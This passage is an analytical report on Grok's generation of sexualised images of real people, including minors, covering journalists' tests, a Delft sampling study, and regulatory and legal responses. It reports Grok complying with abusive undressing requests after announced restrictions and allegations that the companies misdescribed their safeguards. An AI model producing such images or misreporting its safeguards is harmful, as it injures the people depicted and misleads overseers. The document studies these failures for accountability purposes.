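X announced its ban late on 14 January, after most of the fall. Either the ban was already working before the announcement, which would fit X's statement that it had "implemented" the measures, or something else caused most of the fall. The paywall alone doesn't obviously explain it, because a paywall would reduce the number of images but change their mix only if paying users wanted different things from other users. Unannounced changes to the filters seem likely, and some users had probably also grown bored with the joke.

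Much less had changed outside the public account. In mid-January, WIRED, The Verge and the investigative group Bellingcat reported that the app and website were still producing photorealistic nude pictures of real people, even in Britain, according to a timeline by Futurism. Landers and colleagues also found that the standalone tool was unaffected. As of 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures and videos of people it suspected were minors, and it passed them to French regulators.

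On 15 January, Common Sense Media testers still got revealing deepfakes using accounts for people aged 13 to 17. They called it "relatively easy", but that isn't a success rate, so it doesn't show how much the restrictions had helped. Their experience does suggest that people didn't need to be determined adults with unusual skills to get past the restrictions.

The Verge's reporter found that Grok still undressed men by testing it on photographs of himself. Grok complied free of charge in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Nobody was wronged, since he had consented, but Grok could not verify his consent. X's announcement had covered "real people", which includes men. The result suggests that the company built its filters around the pictures in the news and did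 not enforce the general rule it had announced.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported the test in which Grok complied with most prompts. It appeared on 3 February, two days after Indonesia restored access and four days after Apple told the senators that Grok had substantially improved. Some of the testing may have come before the version Apple approved. Otherwise, the version Apple considered substantially improved still left a great deal of room for abuse.

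The Irish Examiner's version of the same reporting said @Grok was no longer producing "the same flood" in public. So the restrictions worked best where journalists, researchers and ministers could see the results. That difference is partly welcome, because public replies were the most harmful feature of the episode. But it also means that public reaction is a poor check on what people generate in private, which nobody outside the company can count.

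By June, edits that undressed real people had apparently become rarer, but WIRED went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of celebrities and one politician. Some showed full nudity or sexual acts, IBTimes UK reports, and some were photorealistic.

WIRED's search can't show how common such material is, because Grok keeps users' creations private by default and the public links are a small and unusual selection. The site also hid the dates, so some of the material may predate the filters, although a few items had appeared on X only days before. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from the website and the links from X, so journalists had in effect moderated the batches they found. Ajder judged that Grok still had not reached the standard of the other mainstream tools.

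### The Delft study

The most careful measurement of what remained after January comes from Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In late 2025 they asked X for data under the Digital Services Act's rules on researcher access, and X refused. So they set up ten accounts, which probably broke X's rules, and had each load @Grok's page of replies at random times of day. Each visit returned around 20 recent conversations. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected about 60,000 conversations a day, a roughly random sample of @Grok's public activity.

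They then narrowed the sample down in stages.

| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Collected | 2,039,067 |
| Grok had generated an image | 51,477 |
| Images still available for analysis | 50,041 |
| Flagged by an AI model as abuse | 2,643 |
| Confirmed by a person | 1,526 |
| Confirmed, and the user wrote about someone else | 1,469 |

A conversation counted as a case only if it contained an explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The researchers first used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to flag conversations that appeared to meet both conditions. One researcher then checked every flagged conversation and rejected about four in ten.

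The 1,526 confirmed cases are 3.05 percent of the 50,041 conversations. In 57 of these cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have been sexualising their own photographs. Without those cases, the share is 2.94 percent. The researchers admit that the wording of a request is only a rough guide to consent. A man writing about his girlfriend may have her agreement, and a stranger can pretend to be the woman in the photo.

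To check the model, three of the researchers independently judged 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.73 on whether the user had asked for abuse and 0.74 on whether Grok had complied, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly over whether a picture was intimate, whether the person was real, and what was happening when an earlier image was missing. If their majority view is taken as correct, the model found about 98 percent of the true cases.

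That 98 percent gives limited reassurance about missed cases. Half of the test sample consisted of flagged conversations, but the model flagged only about one in 19 in the full data. Only 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations were checked by hand. If one in 100 of the unflagged conversations was a real case, the study missed about 470, and the true rate would be about 4 percent instead of 3. A sample of 100 is too small to rule this out.

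Errors in the other direction are also possible. The researchers had one person make the final decisions so that as few people as possible would see the material, and another person might have decided some cases differently. The rate is probably between 2 and 5 percent, an estimate precise enough for most purposes.

The study has no data from before the January restrictions, so it can't show whether they reduced abuse or by how much. It also leaves out private use, deleted conversations and every request that Grok refused, so 3 percent is not the chance that an abusive request succeeded.

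The study does show that banned edits kept getting through for weeks, with cases throughout the study period. X had promised that @Grok would not edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, yet the sample alone contains about 41 confirmed cases a day, all posted publicly. On most days they made up a few percent of image conversations, with a peak slightly above 6 percent. Three quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of change, which helps explain why they were not blocked, since each change may look harmless by itself.

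About 86 percent of the cases targeted one person, and 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women. Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often. The model classed 23 percent of the targets as private individuals, but it got people's public roles right only about half the time, so that number is very rough.

The figures on repeat users are the most useful to the company. The sample contained 19,998 people who had asked @Grok for an image, and 839 of them were behind the confirmed cases. Of these, 669 accounted for one case each, and the other 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2 percent of the total. If X had permanently suspended each of these 170 after their first case, and none had come back, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45 percent. The real share of repeat abuse is probably higher, because the sample includes only some of each person's activity.

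By then only paying subscribers were supposed to be able to generate images with @Grok, so X presumably had payment details for nearly all of these people. It had defended the paywall as a way to hold them to account. Some may eventually have lost their accounts, but repeat users contributed a substantial share of the cases throughout the five weeks, so X was apparently not catching them quickly.

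### Why 3 percent is not a fall from 53 percent

The Delft result and the first AI Forensics report measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the restrictions cut abuse from 53 percent of Grok's images to 3 percent.

The 53 percent covers every image that showed a person in minimal clothing, and nobody checked what the user had asked for. It includes men, people who don't exist, users who asked for a picture of themselves, and women who were already wearing a bikini in the original photograph. The 3 percent covers only conversations in which a user explicitly asked Grok to sexualise a real person and Grok did so. But it can include pictures that AI Forensics would not have counted, such as a fully dressed woman put into a sexual pose.

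Suppose 50 of every 100 images show minimal clothing, and 15 of those are edits the Delft researchers would confirm. The Delft team would report 15 percent and the other team 50 percent for the same images. If the restrictions then cut the 15 to three, abuse would have fallen by 80 percent, but a reader who compared 50 with three would think it had fallen by 94 percent. The 15 is invented, and nobody knows the real number for December.

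The users also differed. In December anyone could ask @Grok for a picture, but by February only subscribers could, and people who pay for Grok may be more or less inclined to abuse it than those who don't.

AI Forensics' own measure gives the fair comparison, a fall from about half to below 10 percent. Fontana and colleagues' figure of 3 percent is compatible with that if roughly a third of the remaining pictures in minimal clothing were abusive edits. Both figures are shares, and the number of victims depends just as much on how many images Grok was making, which the paywall had also reduced.

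### Growth, money and customers

While governments were condemning Grok, more people were using it. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had brought record engagement, but he did not mention the pictures. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls that Musk first responded to the undressed images with laughter and later praised the growth too. She describes a much more serious tone in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued.

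Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok, long dozens of places below ChatGPT among the free apps in Apple's store, rose into the top ten in January. The scandal may explain part of the 72 percent rise in daily downloads, because it brought Grok to wider attention, but Musk was also promoting a new model. The figure averages eight days before the paywall with eleven days after it, so it can't show whether the restrictions drove any users away. Over those weeks, however, the outrage did not drive new customers away overall.

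This gave the company a reason to restrict as little as it could, and the restrictions it chose fit that reason fairly well. The paywall turned some of the demand into subscriptions, the geoblock applied only where the law required it, and the company changed the app last, while its downloads were growing. A company that only wanted to stop the abuse could have switched off edits of real people everywhere on the first day and restored them once the filters worked.

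The reaction did lead xAI to spend some money on prevention. It advertised new safety jobs, including one to build systems that detect abuse and threats to children, and another for a manager to handle police requests. The advertisements don't show that xAI filled the jobs, but even a few hires would have greatly enlarged its tiny safety team.

There is less evidence about investors. SpaceX's purchase of xAI tied xAI's funding to another of Musk's companies and probably made xAI less dependent on outside investors who might have been put off. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares in May, it warned that Grok's more irreverent modes carried "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery. It still offered those modes, so it had evidently decided they were worth the risk. The downloads and the share sale don't show what advertisers on X did.

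The scandal did not visibly deter the American military. ForkLog reported in mid-January that Grok was due to join the Pentagon's network that month, alongside Google's AI. The plan may well predate the scandal, so it is weak evidence that officials considered the pictures and decided they didn't matter. Still, xAI could expect to gain a very large government customer in the same month that three other governments blocked its product.

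## What regulators and courts have done

The national blocks on Grok lasted about three weeks at most. Investigations and lawsuits are slower, but they could force a provider to change its safeguards permanently or to pay victims. The laws behind them differ in what they require, and a company could comply with some without blocking any pictures.

| Legal basis | What a provider would have to do | Position in early December 2026 |
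|---|---|---|
| Platform duties | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal images on its platform | EU and British investigations of X open |
| Product ban | Build safeguards that reliably prevent such images, or stay off the market | In force in the EU since 2 December |
| Consumer protection | Describe its safeguards truthfully and, on Oregon's theory, have adequate ones | State lawsuits undecided |
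| Privacy law | Have a lawful reason to process the photograph | Canadian finding against the companies; Irish and British inquiries opened in February |
| Personal injury | Compensate victims and possibly block further pictures of them | Lawsuits in New York, California and London |
| Criminal law | Avoid knowingly taking part in an offence | French investigation, with no reported charges |

### X's duties under the DSA

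The DSA requires very large platforms to identify the serious risks their services create, judge how likely and severe those risks are, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission can therefore find X in breach for not examining Grok properly, without proving that any particular picture was illegal.

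X does not seem to have examined Grok at all. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions or assesses Grok as a risk. X may have written the first before Grok existed, but xAI built the chatbot into X in late 2023, and X added an image generator in August 2024.

Vergnolle studied the legal and technical connections between X and Grok, which she found comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have assessed it in both cases. X could argue that another company made Grok. Vergnolle's conclusion seems clearly right for the @Grok account, which posts on X, but is more debatable for the separate app. Her full study is forthcoming, and the Commission may disagree about which variants X had to assess.

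Vergnolle also found that X's reports focus mostly on checking minors' ages and controlling their access to the platform when they cover the protection of minors. In one report, X calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classes its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X has it under control. xAI gave sexualised deepfakes the same low rating in its privacy assessment.

The Commission's investigation, opened in January 2026, was still pending when Vergnolle published her article on 3 December. That same day, the Commission took the next formal step in a separate case against Meta, which gives an idea of what X can expect. It preliminarily found that Meta had assessed the risk of scam advertisements badly and done too little about them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now inspect the file and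 reply. If the Commission still thinks Meta broke the law, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Meta case took 32 months to get from opening to preliminary findings. At that speed, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in September 2028. The Grok case could go faster, since the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening a case over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising records and its refusal to give researchers data. That fine was unrelated to Grok's pictures.

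### Ofcom's investigation

Britain's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties. X must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Intimate image abuse and CSAM are priority offences under the Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026.

The Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot lets users interact, provides search or produces pornographic material, and that many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside it. When Ofcom opened its investigation into X, it was still assessing whether xAI might also have broken the law. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this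 investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom could therefore win its case against X and still change little about the separate Grok app, where testers found the most explicit pictures.

Ofcom also ran its own tests. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced in February that its researchers would audit X and Grok over the following weeks, using Ofcom's accounts and devices. The Delft researchers were collecting data in the same period and found @Grok still making edits that X had said it would block. If Ofcom's accounts found the same, it has evidence that these edits continued after X's promised fix.

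Ofcom has narrowed its investigation of X, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It had found that some accounts without a verified adult age could still see pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding. Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. It is now concentrating on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images of adults, and on X's system for handling complaints.

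The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had also met targets it agreed with Ofcom in May for reviewing reports of suspect posts more quickly. Those targets concern hate and terrorist content, not Grok's images.

Nine months into the case, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice. It would issue one if it had reasonable grounds to think X broke the law. The notice would set out Ofcom's views and evidence, and X could respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

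Ofcom's strongest power is to ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies or advertisers to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it in Britain. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, explains why these measures are slow:

- Ofcom has to show that the breach is continuing. If a service blocks British users or goes offline, Ofcom can't get an order in advance in case it returns.
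- An interim order is supposed to be the quick option, but in practice it requires about as much evidence as a full one.
- Ofcom can't get an order just because a company refuses to pay a fine.
- A court has to approve the measures, which takes time even when the facts are clear.

Griffiths suggests a new power that would let Ofcom require a provider to act during an investigation in urgent cases. Ofcom could have used such a power in January, when the number of images was rising by the hour. Without it, X can weaken the case for an order by fixing the problem after the damage is done, as long as the fix works. Independent retests like the Delft study therefore matter legally, because they can show whether a breach is continuing.

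Ofcom has so far collected less than 2 percent of the money it has imposed in fines. It has issued 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, to 11 providers, and only two providers have paid, a total of £135,000. But most of the providers are small and based overseas, and Griffiths expects larger firms to pay, partly because they are more likely to have British assets that Ofcom can pursue. A fine should be much easier to collect from X than from an anonymous nudification site.

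### The EU ban on nudification

A ban on AI nudification began to apply across the EU on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and applies to the AI system itself, whether or not it is connected to a social network.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the ban. Companies may not offer or use in the EU any AI system that makes or alters lifelike pictures, video or sound showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or showing the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The exception is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" from that person. A second provision bans systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, unless national law provides a defence.

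Taken alone, this wording could ban almost any capable image generator, since a skilled user can probably get a forbidden picture out of most of them. The law therefore limits the ban on providers to two situations. In the first, making such material is the system's intended purpose, as it is for a nudification site. The second covers general systems and has two parts, both of which must be true:

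1. The forbidden material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent this and correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general chatbot with weak safeguards can fall under the EU ban on nudification apps, even if its maker never intended it to create nude images of people. Kitson (2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A provider can stay on the market if it has good filters and fixes them when they fail, even though somebody will occasionally get past them.

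Grok in December 2025 would probably have met both conditions. Ordinary users got sexualised pictures of strangers by asking, without modifying anything, and the company took weeks to restrict the tool. The words "intimate parts" are a bigger obstacle, because a picture of a woman in a bikini does not normally show them. Most of the public pictures that researchers counted showed people in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing. The ban would therefore have covered the nude pictures from the app and website much more clearly than the many bikini edits on X.

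The Commission could still clarify this. It has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Transparent clothing is an obvious hard case. Under the law, though, an edit that neither exposes more of someone's intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act does not count as manipulation, so a photographer can still brighten a nude portrait.

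AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued in April that the ban should cover only systems without adequate safeguards, which is close to the final rule for general systems. It also wanted to require systems to ask for consent before depicting a real person. The provisions Jarovsky quotes do not require this. Most providers will presumably find it simpler to block explicit pictures of real people altogether.

AlgorithmWatch also worried about open-source developers. The phrase "significant technical modification" gives them some protection, since a developer can argue that its model made such pictures only after other people had retrained it. It gives much less protection to a developer whose model produces pictures of people undressed without any retraining.

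The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The fine is therefore a far greater threat to SpaceX than to a nudification site with a turnover of €1 million, which would risk at most €70,000. The site's owner might treat that as a cost of doing business.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. A check that early is weak evidence of how well the ban will work, but hosts and regulators had months of warning, and the sites evidently did not withdraw on their own.

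Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the DSA. Her criticism is fair in X's case, because a proper risk assessment might have led the company to add safeguards before December 2025. But the DSA applies to very large platforms and search engines, while the new ban covers standalone apps of any size. Regulators can also apply the ban without deciding whether Grok belongs to X. Outside Europe, the nearest equivalent is Minnesota's law, which an appeals court has put on hold.

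### Consumer protection in the United States

American states began by writing to xAI. In January 2026, the attorneys general of 35 states and territories asked how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual sexual images, remove those it had already made and act against the users responsible. They also demanded that every X user be able to decide whether Grok could edit their posts, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office. This control would give xAI some of the information about consent that its filters lack, but it would not help a woman whose photograph someone else uploads.

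The North Carolina Department of Justice acknowledged at the time that xAI's new measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualised images. It also noted that removing intimate images on request would become a legal duty in May, when the Take It Down Act became enforceable. In California, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* accuses the company of breaking state laws on CSAM, intimate images and unfair business practices, and gives it five days to confirm what it is doing about the alleged violations. This was a prosecutor's demand, and no court had ordered xAI to comply.

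The City of Baltimore was the first government to sue. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, seeks civil penalties and an injunction under a local consumer protection ordinance. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. New Mexico sued a week later.

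Virginia and Oregon both allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Virginia claims that the companies misrepresented which safeguards they had and how well they enforced them, and deliberately concealed risks. Part of the evidence is X's statements in January about blocking edits of real people. Rankin reports that Virginia calls these statements "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make such images in the app and on the website.

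*Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, presents the case as one for millions of Virginians with X accounts, who believed their data and images would be safe. This framing treats people who posted ordinary photographs as consumers too, even if they never used Grok. It fits victims who had no account less naturally.

A claim about misleading assurances depends on what the company promised. A provider that openly sold an unfiltered image tool and promised nothing would be hard to sue this way, and one that lost such a case could comply by promising less. xAI's marketing may help its defence, since a customer who had read about "spicy" answers had less reason to expect strict safeguards. But X's later assurances were specific, and the people who relied on them often had not wanted spicy answers.

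Oregon also alleges that the companies failed to disclose serious defects they knew about when people received the product. It further argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice, meaning one so unfair that the law forbids it. This second claim matters most for other providers because a warning label or more honest advertising would not defeat it. If Oregon wins on it, a provider would need adequate safeguards before offering such a tool in the state, and the court would have to decide what counts as adequate.

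The companies say that they prohibit this material and that users deliberately got around their protections. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes SpaceXSI as saying it tests and changes those protections "as abusers change tactics", and reports that the company has now sued at least three users. This answer is reasonable for users who worked hard to defeat a filter, but poor for the many who made a plain request. Popular AI reports that Virginia's own investigators were still getting inconsistent results shortly before the state sued.

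Virginia also argues that most major AI developers designed their products to prevent people from making sexualised images. The companies can dispute that comparison, because WIRED found users of ChatGPT and Gemini making bikini pictures of women in December 2025. Virginia's argument would be stronger if it compared how the companies responded once they knew people were making such images.

The possible penalties depend on how a court counts violations. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. If Virginia's court counted 20 misleading statements, the maximum would be $50,000, a negligible sum for SpaceX. If it counted a million misled account holders instead, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Oregon wants its court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. Both states also want the companies to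 give up their profits from any violations.

An injunction could matter more than the money. According to Popular AI, the injunction's wording would determine what the companies have to change and how much freedom their engineers have to choose the method. A court could order a result, such as no sexualised edits of real people without consent, and let the company work out how to achieve it. It could instead list required filters, which would be easier to check but would soon be out of date.

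### Privacy law

Privacy regulators ask whether a company had a legal basis to process the photograph, which it needs even if the resulting image is not obscene. This approach probably suits a privately made edit that puts someone in a bikini better than the EU's new ban does.

In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken the country's private-sector privacy law, and did not accept that consent was the users' responsibility. A provider that followed the finding would need its own way of preventing edits without valid consent. But the commissioner cannot fine companies under this law, and only the Federal Court can issue a binding order.

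Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, opened an inquiry in February. It covers four duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law: to follow the basic principles of fair processing, have a legal basis, build data protection into the design, and assess high-risk processing in advance. The last two come closest to requiring a first line of defence, because a company has to meet them before it offers the feature. xAI may have trouble with the duty to assess risks, since it left @Grok out of its privacy assessment.

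Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February, the same day Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its powers. In this case online safety law applied only to the platform, but privacy law could still apply to the company that built the model.

GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Neither the Irish nor the British inquiry had led to a publicly reported fine over Grok's images by early December. The Irish regulator can also order a company to stop a kind of processing, which would be a useful outcome too.

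### Lawsuits by victims

Victims can sue for compensation, which regulators generally do not get for them. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026. She said users had made sexualised images from her photographs, including one of her as a child. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed a class action in California in March, over CSAM that a Grok user had made from their pictures without their knowledge. They want damages and an immediate order banning Grok from producing such images.

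The class action has since grown more serious. Vergnolle cites a September report of accusations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM, and an amended complaint in which plaintiffs allege that the company failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". These allegations concern the product's design, so the plaintiffs do not have to show that anyone at xAI knew about a particular picture. They do have to connect the missing safeguard to the harm, which should be easier where xAI's records contain the request, the photograph and the result.

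Jess Asato sued in London in June for misuse of private information. The order she wants would protect only her, whereas the Tennessee teenagers want a ban that would protect everyone. An individual order may be easier for a judge to grant but could be awkward to carry out, because the company would probably need to store a digital template of her face and compare it with the faces of everyone in the photographs users upload. Blocking sexualised edits of all real people would avoid this and would not require each victim to go to court.

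### The French criminal investigation

French ministers reported Grok's sexual images to prosecutors on 2 January 2026 and called them "manifestly illegal". Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data extraction. They widened the case to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial, and on 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency.

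The prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not appear. His absence makes him harder to question but does not stop the investigation, as the prosecutors pointed out. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, they suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value.

That suspicion would be difficult to prove. Musk promoted the editing feature and joined in the bikini trend, but he may have done both for attention rather than to raise a share price. Criminal law is also poorly suited to improving a filter, since a conviction punishes past conduct without specifying what a safe product looks like. The threat of prosecution may still influence executives, because the company can pay a fine but they have to answer a criminal charge themselves.

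Most ordinary police work has concerned users. Irish police had 244 investigations involving Grok by early March, about half of them related to CSAM.

### Whether Section 230 covers what Grok makes

In the United States, the companies may argue that Section 230 bars some of these claims because users, not the companies, provided the pictures. The law defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A user who posts an existing photograph on X is clearly its provider, but when Grok makes the picture, either the user or the company behind Grok might qualify.

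The argument for protection is that the user chose the victim, supplied or selected the photograph and described the result. On this view, Grok is an elaborate editing tool, and nobody sues the maker of photo-editing software over what a customer draws. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled that a service does not develop unlawful content just by offering "neutral tools" that people misuse. xAI used the same phrase for Grok in its lawsuit against Terry Harwood, perhaps with this ruling in mind.

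But in that case the same court ruled against the company, the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, because it had required users to answer questions that could lead to housing discrimination. A service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. When a user asks Grok to show a clothed woman in a bikini, Grok invents the body under her clothes, and that invented part makes the picture abusive. If Asato is right that the company also rewrote requests and added graphic details, the case for protection is weaker still.

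Ron Wyden, one of the senators who wrote to Apple, co-wrote Section 230 and has said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. His opinion does not bind courts, but the law's text seems to support it, at least for pictures in which the model adds the sexual content. Section 230 more plausibly protects a tool that only crops or copies what a user provided.

The companies' position is harder to defend for pictures that the @Grok account published, because they control that account. If a user instead downloads a picture from the Grok app and posts it from his own account, X may still be protected as its host, but Grok's developer could face a lawsuit for making it.

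Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law or on regulators in Europe and Canada. It is also a weak defence against the claim that the companies lied about their safeguards, because they made those statements themselves. This may be one reason Virginia and Oregon chose consumer protection law.

Oregon's claim about inadequate safeguards is the one most likely to make other providers build better safeguards, but it is also the one the companies have the best chance of defeating with Section 230, because they can argue that it really concerns what users made. Oregon can reply that it concerns the product's design. After a fatal car crash, parents sued Snapchat's maker over a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, and in 2021 the same appeals court let them proceed because they were challenging the company's own product. The state court hearing Oregon's case does not have to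 follow that decision but may find it persuasive.
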